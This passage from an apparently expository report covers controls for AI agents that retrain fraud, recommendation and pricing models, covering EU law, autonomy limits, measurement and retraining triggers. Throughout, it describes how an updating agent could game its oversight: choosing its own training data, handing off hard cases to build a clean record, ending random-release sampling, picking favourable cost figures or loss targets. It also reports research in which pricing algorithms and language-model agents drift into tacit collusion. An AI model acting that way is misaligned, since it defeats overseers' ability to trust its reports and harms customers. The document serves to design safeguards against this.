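The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also treats planned changes differently from unplanned ones, though only for systems it classes as high-risk. Before such a system enters use, its provider (usually the firm that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

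Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended other parts of Articles 3 and 43 but not these rules.

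An agent that retrained a credit model within documented limits would probably fit the exception, but probably not if it could also rewrite those limits, because nobody could have described the resulting changes beforehand. The Act is looser than the FDA's scheme in that providers of credit and insurance systems carry out the assessment themselves, so no outside body has to examine the planned changes first.

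Many of these systems are not high-risk under the Act. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and its entry on creditworthiness and credit scores expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

| System | High-risk use under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, excluded from the credit entry |
| Pricing life or health insurance for individuals | Yes |
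| Pricing car or home insurance | Not listed |
| Ordinary retail pricing | Not listed |
| Recommending videos or products | Not listed |
| Targeting job advertisements | Yes, under the employment entry |

The classification depends on the intended use, so the same model can move from one row to another. If the card issuer began using its fraud scores to set customers' credit limits, the model could fall under the credit entry. An updating agent might start using the scores this way simply because they predicted who would repay. This is a good reason to keep new uses and new inputs off the list of pre-authorised changes. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and a company with a borderline case should check them.

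The Omnibus postponed the human oversight, logging and other duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Systems already in use before these dates have a grace period. According to the recitals of the European Union's regulation, the grace period ends if the system's design changes significantly after the relevant date, and the full set of duties then applies. A lender whose agent redesigned an old credit model in January 2028 could therefore acquire new legal obligations immediately. Such a lender should require human approval for every design change, including those that pass all the tests.

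### Recommender changes on very large platforms

Most recommendation systems fall outside the high-risk list, but the companies that run the largest ones have duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Its strictest rules apply to very large online platforms, such as YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks from their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must consider how recommender systems contribute to those risks. They must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before deploying any functionality likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and adapting their recommenders, and Article 37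 requires a yearly independent audit.

The platform first judges whether a change is critical. It carries out the assessment before making the change, but does not need the regulator's permission to proceed. The Omnibus gives these rules more weight by putting the Digital Services Act assessment first where an AI system is part of a very large platform, although the EU's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

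This arrangement suits a platform that redesigns its recommender once or twice a year, but it fits less well with agents that run about 100 experiments a week, as YouTube's do. A change that moves a site-wide metric by 0.06% is unlikely to seem critical, but a hundred such changes could alter what children see without triggering an assessment. The Act sets no numerical limit on how much these changes may add up to. A platform could set its own by requiring a new assessment whenever the recommender differs by a set amount from the last assessed version. It could also list changes that always count as critical, such as a new objective or a new way of ranking videos for minors.

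### Whether an agent may change its own autonomy

Someone must control how much autonomy an agent has. Several recent designs let an agent give up autonomy at any time but require human approval before it can gain any. In Weber and Taneja's system, withdrawing a script needs no authorisation, but "the agent never sets its own autonomy". De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues let violations or drift reduce an agent's authority immediately. An increase requires documented human approval, evidence from stress tests, a time limit and periodic recertification.

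The argument for the rule is that an agent that wrongly takes more authority may be hard to stop, whereas one that gives up authority unnecessarily wastes people's time. This is a strong reason to forbid increases, but an agent can still gain power indirectly under a formal ban. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues point out that individually valid permissions can combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised. Suppose the issuer's agent may retrain on newer payments and discard faulty records. It could then choose its own training data by calling inconvenient payments faulty, which no one meant to allow. Reviewers should therefore check what the agent's permissions allow in combination.

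Letting an agent reduce its own autonomy can cause trouble. If the issuer's agent suspends itself on a Saturday night because an attack has produced unfamiliar data, the production model keeps running and nobody updates it. Reducing autonomy is safe only if someone is on duty with the tools to act. Weber and Taneja apply similar reasoning to their scripts. Before promoting one, they check that the version that would replace it still works.

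Some changes to the decision system can also look like cautious steps back. Restoring last month's fraud model may let through fraud that the newer model had learned to stop. Raising the score needed to block a payment disrupts fewer honest customers but makes fraud easier. Neither action reduces the agent's autonomy, so both need their own limits.

An agent could also benefit from handing over only its difficult work. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues let a record of compliant operation count towards giving an agent more authority. If the issuer's agent could pass every difficult update to the fraud team, it would build a clean record on the easy ones. Any training or selection that rewarded a low error rate would favour this behaviour. The issuer should count the work an agent hands over and consider those cases when deciding whether to give the agent more freedom.

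Under a strict reading of the rule, restoring any of the agent's authority after a precautionary pause is an increase and needs full approval. That would make every pause burdensome, and engineers would soon adjust the agent to pause less. A reasonable compromise is to let the duty manager restore authority up to the level that the head of fraud risk has already approved, and to require a new decision only for a higher level.

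So the ban on self-granted increases should stay absolute, while a reduction should require an immediate alert and a person ready to take over.

### The case against tight limits

The drawbacks of tight limits are easiest to see when fraud changes quickly. Suppose a new scam adds 300 undetected frauds a day at the card issuer. If approval for a response takes four days, 1,200 get through, compared with 300 if the agent could respond within a day. The extra 900 are more than the issuer normally misses in four days. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list delay, unnecessary restriction and lost business among the drawbacks that a field trial of such controls would have to measure, but they have tested their own controls only in simulation. A firm will therefore have to estimate these drawbacks from its past incidents.

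A badly designed limit can even be most restrictive during an attack. The earlier example set a fixed ceiling of 6,000 blocked payments a day. If fraud tripled to 3,000 cases a day and the model still caught 80% of it, the model would block 2,400 fraudulent payments and about 4,200 good ones, or 6,600 in total. To stay under the ceiling, the agent would have to make the model more lenient during the attack. A limit relative to the reference version avoids this, because the attack raises the number of blocks under both versions. The emergency rule in the example list deals with the remaining problem, a pattern of fraud that neither version recognises.

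Limits also prevent some improvements. A person who spent an hour reviewing each of the YouTube agents' experiments would need about 100 hours a week. For a recommender, whose results arrive quickly, waiting for approval would remove much of the benefit of having an agent. A fraud team loses less by waiting, since it can't confirm most of its results for a month.

Limiting an agent to small changes may also prevent it from ever reaching a better model that differs greatly from the current one. A new type of model might catch more fraud after a full redesign but perform worse at every stage before that. Weber and Taneja similarly report that learning can halt when a test admits a new version only if it is no worse than the old one. The issuer's fraud test allows a new model to miss 210 frauds when the production model misses 200, and larger redesigns can still go to a person for approval.

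The expiry date lets the issuer correct limits that it set too tightly. At each renewal, the reviewers can look at every request that exceeded a limit, what people decided, and how the approved changes turned out once the chargebacks arrived. If the agent asked twelve times to move the threshold by 3%, and people approved all twelve requests and losses did not rise, then a limit of 3% would be reasonable. The reviewers should first check that someone examined those requests properly, because twelve approvals given in a few seconds each would be weak evidence that the changes were safe.

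## Choosing performance measures the AI cannot redefine

Limits determine when an agent must ask a person to approve a change. That person needs to know whether the change is an improvement, but an agent that grades its own work may supply misleading figures. Suppose the card issuer's agent proposes a stricter fraud model that blocks 10,000 payments a day instead of 5,000.

| Per day | Current model | Stricter model |
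|---|---|---|
| Payments blocked | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Frauds stopped | 800 | 850 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 150 |
| Good payments refused | 4,200 | 9,150 |
| Share of blocks that are fraud | 16% | 8.5% |

If the issuer judged the agent on fraud losses alone, the agent could correctly report a 25% improvement, assuming frauds of similar size. But only 50 of the 5,000 extra blocked payments are fraudulent. The other 4,950 are good, which means 99 wrongful refusals for each additional fraud stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrongful refusal costs the issuer, and an agent that could choose the figure for that cost could justify either model.

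Even when people define a measure, the agent may determine which outcomes get counted. For example, if the agent could make the dispute form harder to find, chargebacks would fall and so would recorded fraud. The issuer needs at least one measure that the agent neither defines nor fully controls.

### Why blocked payments distort the figures

The issuer never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines it as a situation in which an earlier decision determines whether the outcome becomes known, so outcomes are known for only a non-random part of the population. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease.

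A firm that counts every blocked payment as fraud overstates how much fraud its model catches. The issuer's current model would appear to catch 5,000 of 5,200 frauds, or 96%, when it really catches 80%. The stricter model would appear to catch 98.5%. Under this measure, an agent could raise its score just by blocking more payments.

Ignoring blocked payments is no better, because the issuer would then count only missed frauds, which fall as the model gets stricter. Customer complaints help a little, but many people whose payment fails will use another card instead of complaining.

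Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes their usual remedy, reject inference, which estimates the missing outcomes from the applicants they accepted. The issuer could similarly extrapolate from payments that scored just below its threshold of 0.90 to those above it. This works only if the pattern continues above the threshold, which the issuer cannot check because it has no outcomes there.

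*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even if the records contain everything relevant. It proposes filling in some of the missing labels with experts' judgments on cases where they consistently agree. Fraud analysts could do this for the most obvious frauds. But if the analysts shared a mistaken suspicion of payments from one country, their labels would preserve it.

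### Waiting for outcomes

Even for payments that go through, the figures are incomplete at first. Suppose that half of the issuer's chargebacks arrive within 15 days and nearly all within 30. If a model misses 200 frauds a day, only 100 of each day's missed frauds will be known 15 days later. An agent that compared this figure with the complete figure for an older model would conclude that the new model had halved missed fraud.

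The issuer can avoid this error by comparing both models on payments of the same age or by waiting the full 30 days. People, not the agent, should set the waiting period. Early figures can still serve as a warning. If 15-day-old payments already show 180 frauds, the issuer has no reason to wait another two weeks before acting.

### Letting a random 1% through

The most reliable remedy for selective labels is to let through a small random share of the payments that the model would block and see what happens. At 1%, the issuer would release 50 payments a day. After 30 days it would have 1,500 cases, of which about 240 should prove fraudulent. The margin of error for the fraud rate, at 95% confidence, is

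1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 / 1,500) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2 percentage points either way. The issuer would therefore estimate its precision at between 14% and 18%. The stricter model's 8.5% would fall well outside that range.

The sample also gives an estimate of how much fraud the model stops. If 14% to 18% of the 5,000 blocked payments are fraudulent, the model stops roughly 700 to 900 frauds a day. With the 200 missed frauds included, its recall is between about 78% and 82%.

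Random release works because it gives every blocked payment a known chance of producing an outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates only under assumptions that include "strict overlap", which here means that every kind of payment has some chance of going through. A fixed threshold breaks this assumption because no payment above it goes through, and random release restores it. But if the issuer never releases payments above $1,000, the sample provides no evidence about them.

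Comparing two models takes more data. The candidate from the first section blocks 4,000 payments a day and misses 240 frauds. Suppose the current model blocks those same 4,000 payments plus another 1,000, of which 40 are fraudulent. Releasing 1% of blocked payments yields 300 of the disputed ones in 30 days, including about 12 frauds. Each released payment represents 100 blocked ones, so the estimate is that the candidate would miss 1,200 more frauds a month, or 40 a day. But chance alone could easily produce from 5 to 19 frauds in the sample, which would put the estimate between 17 and 63 a day. The issuer would need several months of data, or a higher release rate for payments just above the threshold, where models disagree most.

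The same applies to small groups of customers. A group with a tenth of all blocks supplies only 150 cases a month, which increases the margin of error to about 6 points. Without any released cases, the issuer could not check whether its model blocks good payments more often in some groups than in others. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), which simulates a fraud detection system, treats selective labels as a problem that firms must address to keep their systems fair over time.

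### What the release costs and who approves it

Releasing 50 payments a day lets through about 8 more frauds, which raises missed fraud by 4%. If each fraud costs the issuer $150, the programme costs $1,200 a day, or $36,000 over 30 days. It also keeps 42 customers a day from being wrongly refused.

The head of fraud risk should approve this cost, because that person answers for fraud losses. The approval should state the release rate, the monthly budget, any maximum payment size and who can suspend the programme. It should also list exclusions, such as payments the issuer is legally required to stop. The issuer should absorb the losses and refund affected cardholders at once, since they did not agree to take part.

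Fraudsters could exploit a system that made a fresh random draw for each attempt, because someone who tried 100 blocked payments would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The issuer can prevent this by drawing once per card per week and limiting how many payments it releases on any card drawn.

The updating agent should have no control over the draw. An agent judged on fraud losses would improve its score by ending the release, and it could justify this as saving $36,000 a month. The issuer should therefore exclude losses on released payments from the agent's score. It should also keep the measurement sample out of the agent's training data, because a model trained on these cases will score better on them than on new ones.

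### How YouTube's agent rewrites the reward

An agent can change the goal of a recommender system. Wang and colleagues give YouTube's Offline Agent several specialised roles, one of which rewrites the reward. The reward is a formula that converts users' behaviour into the value the ranking model learns to predict. If the formula gives more weight to long viewing, the model will learn to rank videos higher if people watch them for longer.

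The agent first queries user logs for patterns. One hypothesis in the paper is that videos people share have higher watch time. The agent then writes a new formula, trains a model on it and scores the result.

To evaluate changes to the model's structure, the agent can compare losses, which measure how far predictions fall from the training target. A lower loss means better predictions as long as the target stays the same. Changing the reward changes the target, so the losses are no longer comparable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a reward based only on clicks, which will produce a lower loss than one combining clicks with satisfaction because clicks are easier to predict.

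Under log loss, a common measure for yes-or-no predictions, a model that has learned only the average rate scores 0.69 on an event that happens half the time and 0.33 on one that happens 10% of the time. An agent that could choose the event could therefore halve its loss without learning anything about users, and could reach zero by choosing an event that never happens.

YouTube's agent therefore scores new rewards with a separate proxy metric that does not depend on the loss. One such metric, long-watch correlation, measures how well the model's predictions match whether people watched past a set duration. Candidates that do well can advance to live tests, where Wang and colleagues judge them by YouTube's business metrics.

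The agent's new reward multiplied the old formula by a factor based on whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site. In live tests, it raised the site-wide metric by 0.05% (95% interval 0.02% to 0.08%) and the watch page's metric by 0.17% (0.13% to 0.22%). Within two weeks, the agent also adjusted four numerical settings in the reward, and this raised the two metrics by 0.05% and 0.21%, respectively. Engineers had tried for several months to find settings that improved both.

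Wang and colleagues describe an agent that can "redefine the business logic of success". In the published design, the agent redefines only what the model learns, and people still choose the business metrics used to judge whether a change was worthwhile. This separation is the system's most important safeguard. It would be stronger if engineers read the results directly from the measurement system instead of relying on the Online Agent to collect them.

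### What people watch and what they say they want

Watch time measures what people did, which can differ from what they say about it in a survey. If someone watched videos until two in the morning, a recommender trained on watch time would count the evening as a success, even if the person said the next day that they wished they had stopped after one video.

YouTube has both kinds of data. Wang and colleagues mention roughly 100 signals and combinations that might approximate long-term satisfaction, including watch time, survey responses and whether users return. But they report no separate survey result for the new reward and do not explain how much weight, if any, surveys have in the two business metrics. The gains therefore show that the agent can improve YouTube's metrics, but not that viewers were more satisfied. The proxy does not show this either, because long-watch correlation and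 the new factor in the reward both measure engagement.

Surveys are too imprecise to judge changes this small one at a time. Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 users in each of two groups, and about 70% in each say they are satisfied. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 1.3 percentage points, many times larger than a typical gain from one of the agent's changes. A survey is much more useful for measuring the combined effect of a hundred changes.

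To measure the combined effect of the agent's changes, the platform needs a holdout group, a randomly chosen share of users who stay under a fixed or simpler treatment. The effects of the seven watch-page changes that Wang and colleagues report sum to a 0.20% gain on the site-wide metric, but they were measured separately, and the changes may have a different effect together. Some of a gain may also fade as the novelty wears off. Keeping 1% of users out of the agent's changes for six months would measure the combined effect directly, and surveying both groups would show whether satisfaction had moved in the same direction as viewing.

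An ordinary script that retrains the holdout group's model on schedule, using a reward that people wrote, gives a fairer comparison than leaving the group with last spring's model. The difference between the groups then measures what the agent has added. Last spring's model would make the agent look too good, because any model gets worse over time if it isn't retrained.

A holdout group takes longer to show a change in fraud. If the issuer kept 1% of its cards under a scripted model, the model would miss about 60 frauds a month on those cards. Chance alone would move that number between roughly 45 and 75, so only a change of more than a quarter would stand out. Over a year, that margin would shrink to about 7%. The issuer must also check that customers in the group do not suffer noticeably more fraud than others, and end the holdout if they do.

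### Pricing algorithms that learn to charge more

In pricing, even an accurate measure that people control can mislead if it covers only the firm's profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers offered similar products and each used its own algorithm to set prices. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

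Each algorithm used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error. It could choose among 15 prices and remember both sellers' prices from the previous period. For each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices (the state *s*) and each price it might choose next (the action *a*), it kept an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the long-run profit. After each period, it updated one estimate:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [profit + δ × best Q in the next state].

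Here α controls how fast each algorithm learns, and δ controls how much weight it gives future profit. At first the algorithms chose prices at random, but over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ the profit if one monopolist set both prices. Δ is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, it ranged from 70% to 90%. In the main case, which they ran 1,000 times, it averaged 85%. With three sellers it fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

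High prices alone could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn. To test this, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other then cut its price too, and both prices climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time. When the researchers had the algorithms give much less weight to future profits, which weakens the threat of punishment, the profit gain dropped to 16%.

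In the main case, a profit gain of 85% means each seller earns about 44% more than under competition. A firm that checked only whether its new pricing model raised profit would approve it, and so would its competitor. Customers would pay more, but neither firm would see a problem in its figures. Competition law may not prohibit such prices, because it mainly targets explicit agreements.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

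In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in real markets. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Germany collects detailed data on fuel prices. They could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to competitors.

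Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such markers changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, so the team used adoption across each station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

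Adoption raised margins by an estimated 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. These percentages apply to the margin, not the pump price. If a station normally earned 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add about 3 cents.

The pattern fits the simulations well. If the software only helped stations to predict demand, a station without competitors should have benefited too. Stations in markets where all had adopted the software also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and do not know which product each one used. Competing stations might have bought the same product, which could itself help to coordinate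 prices.

### Language models as price setters

In a typical setting, the Q-learning algorithms of Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years if they set one price every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, but a real firm would hardly tolerate such a long experiment.

Language models remove this obstacle. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed pairs of agents based on GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices settled well above the competitive level. An August 2026 revision reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a newer model.

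Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect. Fish and colleagues ran 21 trials with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged more. A firm whose updating agent may edit a pricing agent's instructions could therefore raise its prices without anyone deciding to.

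The information an agent receives may matter as much as its instructions. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical products in markets where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Agents that set a price every period from a raw history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that received only a summary of their own results, and updated their pricing plan about every 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. In some markets with one agent of each kind, one set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, which kept both prices above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit of such agents must cover how the firm deploys them as well as their prompts and models.

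### How far the pricing results apply

Several findings give reason to doubt that pricing agents will usually behave this way. Many older algorithms compete. In the market that Bichler and colleagues studied, 25 of 28 pairings of standard learning algorithms ended near competitive prices after 10 million periods. The clearest exception was UCB, which kept prices near the ceiling when it faced a copy of itself. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the algorithm's design determines whether prices end up competitive, and most of the evidence comes from markets with only two sellers. Economic theory and laboratory experiments suggest that coordination gets harder as the number of sellers grows.

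Differences between sellers can also hinder collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models agents that value future profit differently. The less patient agent has more reason to undercut, so high prices are harder to sustain. People may also hand over less control than the simulations assume. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), between 45% and 86% of participants chose to use a pricing algorithm, depending on the setting, but the researchers found only limited evidence that this encouraged collusion.

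Given these objections, the risk is smaller for a retailer with twenty varied competitors than for one of two petrol stations in a town. Profit is still not a sufficient measure for either, because it can rise through lower costs, better forecasts or weaker competition, and the profit figure alone does not show which.

The retailer should therefore track margins and units sold as well as profit. It can also repeat Calvano and colleagues' test by feeding the candidate a simulated price cut from a competitor and observing how the candidate's prices change. Matching the cut is normal competition, but a sharp cut followed by a steady return to the old high price deserves investigation. Any holdout group kept under a simple pricing rule should consist of whole local markets. If the retailer held back only some products in each shop, competitors would still respond to the shop's other prices, and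 the comparison would miss part of the effect.

### Setting up the measures

Before the updating agent starts work, the firm should take four steps.

1. **Give a named person ownership of the outcome measure.** That person sets its definition, its waiting period and the value of each kind of error. If the card issuer values a missed fraud at $150 and a wrongful refusal at $5, the current model costs $51,000 a day and the stricter one $68,250. At $1 per refusal the stricter model would win, so the agent must not set these values.
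2. **Add guardrail metrics for the people who bear the cost of a narrow success.** Each needs a fixed limit, which ordinary code should enforce.
3. **Start the random release or holdout group before the agent makes its first change.** Otherwise the firm will have no record of how the system performed without the agent. If the issuer begins on 1 November, it will have its first full month of confirmed outcomes by the end of December, a month before the agent's 90-day approval expires.
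4. **Separate write access.** The agent may read most results, but it should not be able to edit the definitions, the random draw, the stored outcomes or the code that calculates the scores. Reviewers should get their figures straight from that code.

The measures will differ between systems:

| | Fraud | Recommendation | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measure | Combined cost of missed fraud and wrongful refusals, after 30 days | Satisfaction in surveys and users' return over several months | Long-run profit, read together with margins and units sold |
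| Guardrail metrics | Good payments refused in each customer group | Complaints, and users' reports of unwanted videos | Margin over cost, and price compared with a simple rule |
| Independent comparison | Random 1% of would-be blocks | 1% of users under a scripted model | Whole local markets under a simple pricing rule |

The firm should test the fourth step by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to change a definition, delete a stored outcome and switch off the random draw. All three attempts should fail and alert the measure's owner. The firm should repeat the test whenever the agent gains a new tool or permission, because access to a shared database or deployment script can let the agent bypass the separation.

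## Deciding when to retrain and on which data

Once its measures are in place, the card issuer has to decide when the updating agent may train a new model and which records it may use, because these choices shape the model before any test begins. An agent that controlled both could retrain just after an unusually quiet month, or leave out the payments that the current model handles worst.

### Four kinds of trigger

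Retraining can start on a fixed schedule, when the incoming data drift, when measured performance falls, or when an agent judges that it is needed.

| Trigger | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Nothing, since it retrains regardless | Any change between two dates |
| Drift in the incoming data | New patterns in the inputs, often within hours | New fraud among payments that look the same as before |
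| Measured performance | A real decline, whatever its cause | Anything more recent than the confirmed outcomes |
| An agent's judgement | Causes that no single number captures, such as news of a stolen card database | Whatever the agent's goal gives it no reason to look for |

A schedule is the easiest trigger to oversee, because reviewers know when to expect a candidate and the agent cannot influence the date. The best interval balances the cost of retraining against the cost of an ageing model. Suppose each retraining costs *R*, including validation and review, and each day of ageing adds *k* to the issuer's daily losses. Retraining every *T* days then costs an average of

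*R* / *T* + *kT* / 2

per day, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*R* / *k*). If *R* is $30,000 and each day of ageing adds one missed fraud a day, at $150 each, the best interval is 20 days. If an agent reduced *R* to $7,500, the best interval would fall to 10 days. An agent that could choose *R* or *k* could justify almost any interval, so people should set both.

A performance trigger responds to the losses that matter to the issuer, but the 30-day wait for chargebacks makes it late. It is also noisy, because if the model misses an average of 200 frauds a day, chance alone moves the daily count between about 172 and 228. A trigger set at 220 would fire about once every two weeks with nothing wrong. A weekly average would almost never cross that line by chance, but it would add several days to the delay.

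### What drift tests can and cannot show

Drift tests need no outcomes, so they can react quickly. Nirujan and colleagues describe a system for detecting network attacks that reported drift within 18 seconds. One of its tests was the population stability index, which compares the shares of the data in each category before and after:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose that 50% of the issuer's payments used to be in domestic shops, 30% online and 20% abroad, and that the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is

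(−0.10 × ln 0.8) + 0 + (0.10 × ln 1.5) ≈ 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063.

Firms customarily investigate values above 0.1, so this shift would not trigger an alert. But if 0.02% of shop payments, 0.1% of online payments and 0.3% of payments abroad are fraudulent, the shift raises the daily number of frauds from 1,000 to 1,280. The index ignores how much fraud each category contains. It would also stay at zero if fraud doubled in every category while each category's share of payments stayed the same.

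False alarms are just as common. If the issuer tests 500 features every day at the 1% significance level, it should expect about five false alarms a day even when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on any day is over 99%, so a rule that retrained on any alarm would retrain almost daily. Dividing the significance level by 500 would reduce false alarms to about one every 100 days.

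A second problem, which that correction does not solve, is that large samples make trivial changes statistically significant. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With a million payments in each sample, a gap of only 0.23 percentage points would be significant at the 1% level.

Drift tests cannot distinguish a faulty data feed from a real change in behaviour. Nirujan and colleagues describe Causal System Maps, which trace a change back through a map of the data sources and software to its likely origin. This could prevent some unnecessary retraining if engineers keep the map up to date.

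*Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a design for forecasting medicine sales, treats drift alarms as a reason to investigate. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) reports that companies that evaluated a new drift detector preferred one that missed few real changes, even if it raised some false alarms, because engineers could check the alarms quickly. That preference makes sense only if someone does check, because when alarms start retraining automatically, each false one causes an unnecessary retraining.

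### What the comparisons found

Dasari gave three retraining policies the same maximum number of retrainings and compared their accuracy after a drift. One followed a schedule and another retrained when recent errors passed a threshold. The third used ADWIN, a detector that compares older and newer errors and signals when they differ by more than chance would explain. These are the results on synthetic data for models that stayed frozen between retrainings:

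| Accuracy after the drift | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a fixed schedule performed clearly best when the data changed once, whether suddenly or slowly. Retraining when the error crossed a threshold did better when the data kept switching between two states, but that difference was not statistically significant. Noise triggered 66–77% of the threshold policy's retrainings, before the drift began. The drift detector ADWIN often failed to detect gradual drift at all.

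Both policies received the true outcomes immediately and would probably do worse with a 30-day delay. Dasari also tried ADWIN on a public fraud dataset, where false alarms used up every permitted retraining in 51 of 54 configurations.

Other studies measure how much a firm can save by retraining less. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), regular retraining over nine years gave an AUC of 0.661, and a drift-triggered policy gave 0.641. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper counts 5 for each retraining and 1 for each recalibration, and reports totals of 45 for regular retraining and 12 for the drift-triggered policy. The one retraining and two recalibrations it lists for the drift-triggered policy add up to 7, not 12, but the saving is large either way.

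Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten forecasting models on sales data from Walmart and from 46 online retailers. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. Even with no retraining for a year, the error of the main forecasts rose by less than 5%. But demand in both datasets was stable, so the result is weak evidence for a firm whose customers or opponents change their behaviour. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) similarly found that weekly or monthly retraining made little difference to revenue in Germany's electricity reserve market.

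*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) studied the energy used to retrain models that predict failures in data centres. Retraining only when a detector found evidence of change used up to 40% less energy than retraining on a fixed schedule, provided the detector was reliable. Training on recent data alone used up to 25% less than training on the full history. A fraud team that trains on recent data should add an archive of confirmed old frauds to every training set, so that the new model still recognises them.

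Most drift detectors don't account for the cost of retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) proposes forecasting how the current model and a retrained one would perform, then choosing the option with the lower expected cost after allowing for uncertainty. On electricity price data, the drift detector ADWIN retrained once on average whether the retraining cost was low or high, while the forecasting method retrained 2.5 times when the cost was low and 0.1 times when it was high. The best numbers, given perfect knowledge of the future, would have been 5.6 and zero.

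For the card issuer, these results favour retraining on a schedule and investigating when a drift or performance alarm goes off. The investigator can request an extra retraining if the alarm has a real cause. Dasari suggests combining a schedule with drift triggers but did not test the combination.

### Leaving the decision to an agent

There is little published evidence on how well a language-model agent judges when to retrain. The closest test is *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli and Ji, 2026), which trained a much simpler algorithm, LinUCB, to choose between updating a model and waiting. LinUCB estimates the reward from each action in the current situation and adds a bonus for actions it has little data on. The reward was the improvement in the model's score, minus penalties for computing time and for each update.

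The model predicted whether flights would arrive more than 15 minutes late. LinUCB updated it at 1.6% of opportunities and reached an average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, of 0.207. Updating at every tenth opportunity gave an F1 of 0.172 and took more than eight times as much computing time. But all the resulting models had a balanced accuracy of about 50%, the same as guessing. Since 17.5% of flights were late, predicting a delay for every flight would have given an F1 of about 0.30.

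In a second experiment, Valli and Ji ran LinUCB on the same data with two different rewards. It made about 8 updates when rewarded for gains in F1 and about 169 when rewarded for gains in accuracy, and F1 was lower with the accuracy reward. The measure used in an agent's reward therefore largely determines how often it will try to retrain. A firm that leaves retraining to an agent should have people set that measure, as well as capping the number of updates.

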